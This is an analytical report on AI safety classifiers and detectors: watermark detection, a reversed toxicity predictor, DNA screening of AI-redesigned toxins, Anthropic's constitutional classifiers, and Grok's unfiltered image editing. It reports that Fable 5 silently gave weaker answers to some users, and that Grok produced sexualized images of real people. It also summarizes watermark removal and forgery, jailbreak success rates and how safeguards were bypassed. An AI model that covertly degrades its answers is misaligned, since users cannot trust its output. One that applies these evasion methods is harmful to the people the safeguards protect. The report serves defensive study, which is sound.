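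A correct flag still does not prove cheating. Anthropic acknowledges that its mark can appear when Claude has only proofread, formatted or translated a person's writing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). CREATe, a copyright research centre, describes complaints from small businesses that Anthropic was going further than the AI Act required. They have a reasonable argument, because the Act exempts standard editing, but a company can't easily tell which of its answers a user will treat as editing.

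### Should everyone have a detector?

Schools can't run the check in that example, because OpenAI offers its text detector only to researchers and expert organizations it approves. OpenAI cited the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Its policy looks narrower than the European code intends, since the law firm Slaughter and May lists users among those who should get detection tools. The code also guarantees journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and regulators unlimited free access.

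Another argument for restricting access is security. The dilemma that Leibowicz and colleagues described also applies to watermarks, because a public detector helps people check whether they have removed a mark. It could also help someone add a false mark to a text and blame the company for that text.

In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), Milis, Sander and colleagues at Meta and the University of Maryland measured how much a public detector would help such attackers. To test removal, they had a language model write watermarked answers to 1,000 questions from an online forum, then tried to erase the watermarks. To test forgery, they tried to add watermarks to people's answers to the same questions. The table gives the success rates for Gumbel-max, a common watermarking method, with a detector set to wrongly flag 0.1% of unwatermarked texts.

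| What the detector tells the attacker | Mark removed by rephrasing | Mark removed by changing 10% of words | Mark forged by rephrasing | Mark forged by changing 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no access) | 70.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Only "marked" or "not marked" | 81.4% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| A score for every token | 99.9% | 72.2% | 20.8% | 56.3% |

Keeping the detector secret does little to prevent watermark removal, since rephrasing alone succeeded 70% of the time. Access to a yes-or-no detector raised that rate by 11 points and hardly helped with forgery. Detailed scores were far more dangerous because the attacker could see from them which words to change. A single score for the whole text is almost as risky, since an attacker can change one word at a time and see how the score moves.

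These results support giving the public a simple verdict and restricting exact scores. Google's website does roughly this for images by reporting only whether it found a mark, though for video and audio it also shows which segments carry one. Daily limits and the ban on software slow repeated testing, but they also stop a newspaper from checking a thousand pictures at once.

A forger can also start with a text that is already marked, which requires no access to a detector. Changing one name in a ChatGPT answer could make it defamatory while leaving most of the mark in place. The detector would still find OpenAI's mark, and readers might wrongly conclude that ChatGPT had written the accusation.

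Milis and colleagues proposed a compromise that uses two secret keys. The generator chooses each token using one of the keys, picked at random. The company then publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other private. In an unedited text, the two marks should be about equally strong. Someone who uses the public detector to edit a text changes only the public mark, so the company can notice the imbalance. In their strongest forgery test, the attack succeeded on almost all the texts, but the company's private check caught most of them. The watermark is somewhat weaker because each key marks only half of the tokens.

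### Generators that leave no mark

Anyone who wants to avoid a watermark can choose a generator that does not add one. Text watermarks such as SynthID-Text are part of the software that picks the next word, not the model's weights, so someone who downloads an open model can use different software. Image watermarks have the same weakness when they are added in a separate step. The original code for Stable Diffusion added a simple watermark to each picture, but users could turn it off by deleting a single line.

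The final version of the European code also softened its requirements for building marks into the models themselves, according to Freshfields. Brookings concluded that watermarking can realistically identify most content from popular models but will be of limited use when the stakes are high.

Suppose a journalist runs a suspicious picture through the detector. Half of such pictures come from AI, 60% of the AI pictures come from generators that add marks, and the detector finds 99% of those marks. If it finds nothing, the probability that the picture came from AI falls from 50% to about 29%. But people trying to deceive will tend to avoid generators that add marks. If only 20% of the AI pictures came from those generators, the probability would fall only to about 45%. The absence of a mark is therefore very weak evidence that a careful forger didn't use AI, though finding one is strong evidence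 in both cases that the picture came from AI.

From 1 January 2027, California will try to reduce the number of unmarked generators. Websites that offer models for download must not knowingly provide one that lacks the required hidden marking, and large social networks must check posts for provenance data and show users what they find. The rule for social networks may lead to more use of detectors than any public website, because people will see the result without having to suspect a picture first. The rule for download sites will be harder to enforce, since users can still remove the marking on their own computers and people already have copies of older models.

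## Chemistry and biology: a toxicity predictor reversed, and DNA screening strengthened in time

Watermarks can't identify a generator's output if its developer leaves them out, and many of the AI programs that design proteins and other molecules are open source. Catching dangerous designs therefore requires classifiers that work without the designer's cooperation. Drug developers already use classifiers to predict whether a molecule will be toxic, and companies that make DNA to order use them to screen customers' requests.

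A drug company reversed its own toxicity predictor in a few hours, so that it guided a generator towards harmful molecules. By contrast, when researchers found a serious weakness in DNA screening software, its makers fixed most of it before the public heard about it.

### A toxicity predictor reversed

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small North Carolina company that looks for drugs for rare and communicable diseases. In 2020, a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited it to discuss how people might misuse AI for drug discovery, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. In a passage quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the company's scientists admitted that they had spent decades using computers to improve health and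 had never considered the question.

Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, tried it with the company's software, in which a generator proposes molecules and predictors score them. The program normally penalizes predicted toxicity, but for this exercise the team had it reward toxicity instead. In under six hours, the program proposed 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity. Urbina, Ekins and colleagues published the result in March 2022 and briefed the White House.

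The company had built the predictor to keep dangerous molecules out of medicines, but a score that ranks molecules by danger can also be used to find the most dangerous ones. The classifier guided the generator, as CLIP guided image generators. As with face recognition, the danger increases as the classifier becomes more accurate.

The team didn't make or test any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many are toxic. Machine learning has been less successful in toxicology than in most of biology, according to *A primer on why computational predictive toxicology is hard*. Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, point out that a molecule that satisfies a model may be physically impossible, or chemists may be unable to make it.

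Even an accurate predictor gives many false positives when dangerous molecules are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a generator's molecules is highly toxic, and the predictor flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of a million molecules, it would flag 900 correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so only about 1 flag in 12 would be right. A generator that searches for high scores will also tend to find the predictor's mistakes, as text generators do with an imperfect reward model.

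The exercise also needed a generator, because a predictor alone can rank molecules someone already has but can't propose new ones. The result therefore doesn't show that publishing a toxicity predictor is dangerous in itself. The risk depends on what else is available, and by 2022 that included similar generators and the toxicity data needed to train a predictor.

### Should developers restrict such predictors?

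Urbina, Ekins and colleagues wanted research on toxicity prediction to continue, but suggested that developers offer their models through an API and share code and data only on request. They also proposed a hotline for reporting misuse and better ethics training for science students. Ekins told Scientific American that an API could limit how many molecules each user generates and produce only those with low predicted toxicity. The developer would then control whether the toxicity score steers the generator toward or away from toxic molecules, which isn't possible once people have downloaded the model.

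Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, thought such regulation could be premature. Past weapons programs had repeatedly shown that what looks possible in theory may fail in practice, and the exercise had not shown that the software would help anyone make a weapon. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought the speed still mattered, because producing so many candidates so quickly could shorten the work.

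In *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, Campbell, Herington and White (2026) treat designing a molecule as one of several steps toward causing harm. A person must also obtain materials, make the substance, test it and deploy it, and each step is a barrier. They aim to hinder individuals and small groups. They don't expect technical restrictions to stop states, which can rebuild the data and models themselves.

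They also explain why the obvious restrictions are weak. A filter around a model does nothing about open models. Leaving the most hazardous entries out of a public dataset is also unreliable, because a model can extrapolate from what remains. They propose making only the hazardous part of the data deliberately inaccurate. So far they have tested this on artificial data and on a harmless chemical property, but not on toxicity.

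Campbell and colleagues add that accurate toxicity predictors are critical for preventing accidents, since a program that designs useful molecules may design poisonous ones by mistake. Restrictions that make predictors worse could therefore cause harm. Restricting access seems most worthwhile for a predictor trained on private data that outsiders could not easily replace. Restricting one trained on public data would inconvenience honest chemists and only briefly delay a capable attacker.

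### How DNA screening works

A biologist can order a piece of DNA online from a company that makes it and ships it within days. A DNA sequence determines which protein a cell makes, so an order could in principle encode a toxin or part of a virus. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) describes the usual safeguard. Software compares each order with databases of known pathogen and toxin sequences and flags close matches for review. The company also checks the customer's identity and workplace, and whether their stated purpose is plausible.

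The screening software is a classifier that was in use well before AI programs could redesign proteins. But its makers had built it for natural sequences, and nobody knew how well it would work on AI-generated ones.

### The Paraphrase Project

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at the company, tested whether DNA suppliers' screening would catch redesigned toxins. They used open-source design programs to produce thousands of altered versions of a toxic protein on a computer. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence while keeping its meaning. Screening at two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, did not flag the designs. The team called this a "zero day", the computer-security term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about.

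| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Wittmann and Horvitz write an internal report and discuss the weakness at a workshop |
| The following 10 months | They work in confidence with suppliers and the makers of screening software, who test and install fixes |
| December 2024 | The team publishes a preprint describing the weakness and the fixes |
| 2 October 2025 | The journal Science publishes the paper, with controlled access to the data |
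| July 2026 | The team publishes a further test of the repaired software |

*The Paraphrase Project*, a summary on Horvitz's website, dates the internal report to 27 October 2023. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised Horvitz at the workshop not to distribute it. Microsoft dates the preprint to December 2024, so the defenders had 13 or 14 months before the weakness became public, not the two years that passed before the Science paper.

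*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the fixes greatly improved detection. The team distributed the fixes to DNA suppliers around the world, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*.

### What the 97% counts

*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, gives an average detection rate of 97% across the screening tools after the upgrades. That figure counts only the designs that a computer analysis judged more likely to work like the original protein. Over a wider set of designs, average detection after the upgrades was 72%, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. Before the upgrades, one tool had flagged only about 23%.

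The narrower figure is more useful, because a design that no longer works as a toxin does little harm if it gets through. But it depends on computer predictions of which designs would work. An average can also be high when one tool is weak, since three tools at 99% and one at 91% would average 97%.

Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues later tested in the laboratory whether such designs function, using harmless proteins as stand-ins (*Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies*, 2025). They found that design programs in common use in early 2024 could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both stayed active and escaped screening. The weakness was therefore probably less dangerous in 2023 than the computer results suggested, but the study provides little evidence about newer programs.

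When the *Science* paper came out in October 2025, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that the risk should be taken seriously, but that turning a sequence into a useful quantity of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money.

### Why the head start worked

The team had few people to reach because a small number of organizations write the screening software that many suppliers use. Repairing four tools therefore improved screening at many companies. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a strategy from the American think tank IFP, counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on DNA synthesis security. Having so few specialists is worrying for most purposes, but it made a confidential repair easier to organize. OpenAI would have had to reach thousands of schools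 and publishers to prepare them for ChatGPT in the same way.

The suppliers also control a physical step, because most researchers have to order DNA to make a protein. A protein design has no effect until somebody makes the protein, whereas a fake photograph can do harm as soon as someone posts it. IFP notes that a supplier learns from an order both what the customer wants and who the customer is. The supplier can investigate before shipping anything.

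That makes false positives much less damaging than they are in a school. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* quotes James Diggans of Twist Bioscience as saying that "close to zero" people have tried to make malicious proteins. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders, one of them malicious, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will have about 1,000 false flags and at most one correct one. A flag would be almost worthless as evidence against any particular customer, but it may be a good enough reason to telephone the customer's laboratory before shipping. An innocent customer loses only some time.

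Finally, the team could distribute the fix privately. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and copied the methods of computer emergency response teams, which keep a flaw confidential until a fix is available. Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes one of the screening tools, helped work out whom to tell. The group decided it might as well include people who could quickly reproduce the experiment themselves, but saw no reason to show outsiders how to do it.

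Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that a software update can't fix most misuse of AI. DNA screening is an exception because it is software.

The design programs were already public when the project began, so this was not strictly a release of classifiers before generators. Anyone skilled enough could have found the weakness independently, but the project gave defenders time to work on it before it was published. That delay was fairly safe because so few people seem to have been trying to exploit the weakness. For the same reason, nobody can show that the project prevented an attack.

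### Publishing with controlled access

The team still had to decide how much to publish. It consulted government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that some wanted full openness so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. *Science* rejected the first submission because it was too vague to reproduce, according to *The Tech*.

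The solution was to publish the findings and entrust the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that had taken part in the project. A researcher who wants access must state their identity, employer and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and the researcher signs an agreement that includes a confidentiality requirement. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the software itself, so that approval for one tier does not give access to the others.

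Under the arrangement, IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, another trusted organization can take over if IBBIS closes, and Microsoft has given an endowment to pay the costs. Perspective API's users had no such protection when Jigsaw decided to close it. Microsoft believes the arrangement was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information. The team used it again for its 2026 data.

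The method may be hard to copy, because university laboratories build many of the newest biological models and few of them have a donor who will fund a review committee indefinitely. Academic employers also give researchers more credit for releasing a tool openly than for managing access to it. In February 2026 other researchers proposed a general version for biological data, with five levels of access modelled on laboratory safety levels. This could spare each team from inventing its own rules, but someone would still have to pay for the reviews.

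### Suppliers who don't screen

Better software helps only if suppliers run it, and eWeek notes that some don't screen orders at all. Until recently, screening in the United States was voluntary. On 5 November 2026 the government announced that researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and machines for making it, from approved suppliers that check orders and customers. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the policy takes effect in stages over 340 days.

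Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency responsible for much of the work, would have enough money for it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and doesn't cover machines already in use. She also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

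Privately funded buyers remain outside the policy. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*, calls on Congress to extend the rules to them. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes the policy will push suppliers to apply screening to all their customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep selling to American buyers, and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

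*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes what the funder Sentinel Bio hopes to see by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers would still get DNA cheaply and with little trouble.

### When the design programs improve

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, concluded that the repaired software remains effective against widely used design programs, although two of the four tools needed further upgrades. They expect it to become less effective as the programs improve, because it still looks for resemblance to known threats. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2026) gives a slightly more optimistic forecast, in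 which screening may prevent widespread access to the worst agents for many years before better protein design gradually undermines it.

Watermarks might help suppliers screen orders. Google DeepMind has built SynthID Bio, a proof of concept that marks AI-designed proteins without degrading their function, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A supplier could be more confident about an order that carried a trusted mark, though the absence of a mark would prove little, as with pictures.

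A more ambitious approach predicts what a protein does instead of comparing it with known ones. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) argues that this is feasible because only a small fraction of possible proteins can function, and recommends starting with toxins. Wittmann and colleagues report that no such system is ready for suppliers to use.

If researchers succeed, the new classifier will have the same weakness as the toxicity predictor. A model that accurately recognizes dangerous functions could also guide a design program towards them much better than a list of known threats can. The companies that build the classifier will therefore have a strong reason not to publish its weights. Suppliers may not need the weights, because they mainly have to know whether to investigate an order, and a hosted service can tell them that without revealing an exact score.

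## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers: filters as a condition of release

Anthropic keeps its filters for dangerous biology on its own servers, so outsiders don't get access to them before a generator is released. But the company released two of its generators, Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, only after it judged the filters good enough.

### How the filters are made

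Anthropic calls these filters constitutional classifiers because each one starts from a "constitution", a written list of what the generator may and may not help with. A recipe for mustard is allowed, for example, and a recipe for mustard gas is not. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company turns such rules into a filter:

1. Claude writes a large number of example requests and replies for each type of content in the rules.
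2. The developers vary the examples by translating them and rewriting them in different styles, including those of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards).
3. They train one classifier to judge requests and another to judge replies. They also train on ordinary harmless requests, so that the classifiers learn not to block too much.

This largely avoids the problem OpenAI had with GPT-3, when it needed text from real customers to finish its content filter. Anthropic's task was easier in one respect, because experts can say in advance which steps towards a biological weapon are dangerous, whereas nobody had written down that people would use GPT-3 to promote dubious medical products.

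Anthropic tested the 2025 system on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, of which 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, which was not statistically significant. Testers found weaknesses in this version. In a week-long public trial, one of 339 participants used a single method to get detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

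### A cheap check first and a fuller one second

For a company that spends $1 billion a year running its models, an extra 23.7% is $237 million. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced this cost with a two-stage design. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Many false positives are acceptable at the first stage because a flagged exchange gets a second check rather than a refusal.

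If the first check uses a fraction *c* of the full check's compute and sends a fraction *f* of exchanges on to the full check, the two together use *c* + *f* times as much compute as running the full check on everything. In the first two-stage version, *c* was about a third and *f* about a tenth, so the two checks used 43% as much compute.

The final version uses a linear probe as its first check, which needs even less computation. While a generator writes, it computes long lists of internal numbers, called activations, which it normally discards. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. For an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. With *c* close to zero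 and *f* at 5.5%, the total falls to about 5.5%.

The second check now judges each reply together with the request, because a reply may be hard to interpret on its own. The system combines this classifier's score with the probe's, which works better than either score alone because the classifier and the probe make different mistakes.

| Design | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Serious failures found by testers | Share of real requests refused |
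|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and replies | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One check on both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious failure here means someone got detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

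The new design clearly saves compute, but the other two improvements are less certain. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% in early 2025 to 0.05%. However, the oldest design in the table already had a rate of 0.073%, so the new design accounts for only a small part of that drop. The final system failed once in 198,000 attempts, whereas the oldest design's rate would have produced about 3.7 failures. If attempts were independent, a system with the oldest design's rate would still have a 12% chance of failing at most once. The final system is probably harder to get past, but one failure is too few to be sure.

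The probe uses the least compute of these filters, but it is the least suitable for release before the generator. It runs on the activations of one particular generator, so the developer can't train it until that generator exists, and outsiders couldn't use it without access to the generator's internals. A separate classifier that takes only text as input has neither problem.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

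Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks, made certain safeguards a condition of release. It required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

It is hard to tell when a model has reached that point. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, fell short of the threshold but had improved enough that the next model might reach it. The company therefore began preparing the safeguards for its next leading model before it knew whether that model would need them. It paid outside testers to attack the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it could find faults without waiting for the next model.

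On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not determined that the model needed them. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 rules.

The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic wanted to stop the model from guiding someone through a whole project, which would take many exchanges, rather than hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula of a nerve agent. If a project needs three dangerous answers and the filter misses 4.4% of such requests at random, the chance of getting all three on the first try is 0.044³, or about 1 in 12,000. But a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on most questions, makes all three answers as easy to get as one, so the company concentrated on universal jailbreaks.

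The safeguards also included more than 100 measures against theft of the model's weights. A thief who had the weights could run Opus 4 without the classifiers. One of the measures limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, since copying a large model takes a lot of bandwidth.

### When the condition is voluntary

A company can withdraw a condition that it set for itself. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that under the older policy, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, published in February 2026. Firstpost reported that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

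Anthropic nevertheless limited its next major advance, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations in April 2026, and said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. It released Fable 5 two months later. A company under competitive pressure can therefore still wait for a filter, but since February customers and governments have had no promise that Anthropic will do so next time.

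### Fable 5's safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organizations. Everyone else got Fable 5, whose classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

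Switching a flagged session to a weaker model makes a false positive less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer. Anthropic could therefore set the filter to flag much more. It needed to, because malicious requests are probably rare and look much like legitimate ones. Suppose that 100 of a million sessions are malicious and that the filter diverts 50,000, including all 100. Only 1 in 500 diverted sessions would be malicious. Few customers would have tolerated refusals in all 50,000.

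Anthropic calls the extra strictness a "safety margin". It sets the classifiers to flag many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. The margin was soon tested:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The US government restricts exports of both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspends access for everyone |
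| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with an improved classifier |
| 7 August | Anthropic narrows the biology filter |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. In Anthropic's view, the researchers had reached only the safety margin. The improved classifier blocks their technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

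Because the company hosts the model, it could replace the filter for every user in under three weeks. A filter can also pass its developer's own tests and still not be good enough. Before the launch, outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the model still went offline because of a narrower failure.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google use similar filters. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the agent as highly capable in biology, much as Anthropic had treated Opus 4. The agent's filter also has two stages, but Cunningham and colleagues note that its first stage checks only whether a conversation is about biology, while Anthropic's checks for signs of harm or a jailbreak. A subject check is simpler to build in advance because it needs no examples of misuse,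 but it sends even harmless biology conversations, such as students' homework questions, to the second stage, which takes more compute.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it began sending some suspicious cybersecurity requests to an older model. Anthropic did the same with Fable 5 four months later. OpenAI let security professionals avoid the rerouting by verifying their identity.

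Google added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025, after tests suggested the model was approaching its warning level for chemical and biological weapons. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind described probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and said their work had informed the probes Google uses in Gemini. They too found that a probe works best together with a larger classifier. Two companies arrived at much the same design, which is some evidence that it is practical, but this doesn't show how much misuse the filters prevent.

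### Grok: an image editor without an effective filter

The best evidence of what a filter might prevent comes from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, whose image generator lacked an effective one. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of women to show them in underwear or bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. On 9 January 2026, X limited the feature to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

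The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of the 4.6 million pictures Grok made in the 11 days from 29 December. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualized, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The 3 million includes pictures of people in swimwear, and the group did not establish how many pictures showed real people who had not consented.

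Suppose xAI had launched the editor with a filter that caught 90% of sexualized pictures and wrongly blocked 5% of the rest. If each person had tried once, the filter would have stopped 2.7 million of the 3 million sexualized pictures and wrongly blocked about 80,000 of the other 1.6 million. Some people would have tried again. If everyone had tried up to three times, with an independent 10% chance of success each time, 27% would eventually have got their picture, and the filter would still have prevented about 2.2 million.

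About 97% of blocks on a first attempt would have been correct, because nearly two-thirds of the pictures were of the kind the filter was built to detect. An imperfect filter is therefore very useful when misuse is common, provided the company controls the generator.

The estimate is rough, but a delay long enough to build the filter would have done xAI little harm. The company announced its restrictions about two weeks into the period the group studied. The basic method was already well known, since OpenAI had launched DALL·E 2 with filters for explicit pictures and celebrities' names nearly four years earlier. Reuters reporters still got Grok to produce some sexualized pictures of people after xAI's later restrictions took effect.

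### Researchers who are wrongly blocked

Biologists are the people most likely to trigger a biology filter. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and Fortune (2026) quoted an Anthropic executive who expected some harmless requests to be blocked. A drug developer could pay for the company's best public model and get answers from the older Opus 4.8 for much of their work.

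Anthropic made the filter so broad because of the results of a test. Its models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a skill that gene therapy researchers need and that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The new models did better than specialized protein models without being trained for the task. As with the toxicity predictor, the worrying ability was judging designs accurately. A filter that allowed ordinary research questions might also have allowed questions like these.

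According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the August update to the filter cut the number of biology requests handed to a weaker model by about 85% in tests. The biggest improvement was for everyday questions, such as what a blood test result means.

Researchers can also apply for exemptions. With Opus 4, Anthropic offered them to organizations it already dealt with, after checking their legitimacy and security. In June 2026 it planned to give a small number of life scientists a version of Fable 5 without the biology filter. These programs help established laboratories much more than students and independent researchers, who may have equally good reasons but no institution to vouch for them. A broad filter seems defensible in the first weeks of a release, when the alternative is no release. It becomes harder to defend the longer it lasts, and Anthropic took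 two months to narrow this one.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Most figures for constitutional classifiers come from Anthropic. Outsiders can try to get past a filter, but they can't measure how often it wrongly blocks other customers, because only the company sees that traffic.

Anthropic gave critics a further reason for distrust by adding a safeguard to Fable 5 that, unlike the switches to Opus 4.8, users could not see. When someone asked for certain help with developing advanced language models, Fable 5 would give a less effective answer without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). A researcher testing Fable 5 could not have known whether a poor answer came from the model's limits or from the safeguard. Fortune reported that open-source developers and AI safety experts objected. Anthropic apologized and made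 the safeguard visible.

Some outside groups have tested the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test before Fable 5's launch, and Anthropic published that unfavourable result. Anthropic also reports that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the original and the improved safeguards extremely strong. The Amazon researchers' finding is better evidence that outside testing works, because it revealed a fault Anthropic had missed.

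Publishing the classifiers would allow more thorough checks, but it would also let attackers practise against them in private. A reasonable compromise is to give independent testers access before release and let them publish their findings without the details of any attack. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to both its models and their safeguards, which allows testing, but the findings won't necessarily be published.

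Testers and companies also need to agree on how serious a failure is. After the dispute over the Amazon report, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common severity scale. The draft scale is based on how much a jailbreak adds to what people can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same.

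### Filters on open weights

Filters don't work as a safeguard once a developer publishes a generator's weights, because users can run the model without them. DALL·E 2, which OpenAI kept on its own servers, and Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, both came with filters for sexual content. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, found no evidence that anyone had used DALL·E 2 to make sexual images of particular people on a large scale. Stable Diffusion and models derived from it became standard tools for making such images.

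The filter was one of several differences. OpenAI had also removed explicit pictures from the training data, required people to register and suspended suspicious accounts. Once Stable Diffusion was available, abusers also had little reason to try to get around DALL·E 2's restrictions. The comparison therefore shows that a controlled release can keep one generator from becoming a tool for abuse, but not that it reduces total abuse.

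In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. These include grooming guides as well as images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 13 photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Both increases are so large that better detection and reporting may explain part of them, but probably not most.

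Kamachee and colleagues looked at which open video generators people used for explicit material. They counted search results for ten popular model families on Reddit and on Civitai, a site where people share modified models. On Reddit, Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion made up 86% of the results in explicit forums, compared with 40% in other forums. On Civitai, Wan accounted for 94% of explicit videos and 91% of the rest, so its dominance there mostly reflects its general popularity. The researchers counted all explicit material, because they had no way to tell which videos showed real people without their consent.

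If a few models account for most of the misuse, a few developers could prevent much of it, but they would have to act before release. One way is to use a classifier to remove explicit or dangerous material from the training data, so that the generator never learns to produce it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering was ten times more effective than later safeguards at preventing people from retraining a model for harm. But filtering can also remove useful abilities. For example, a language model that has never read about dangerous viruses will be less help to someone developing a vaccine.

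Sites that host models can also take down versions made for abuse. People who already have a copy keep it, but most casual users will not look for one elsewhere. Kamachee and colleagues argue that such obstacles reduce harm even though determined people get around them.

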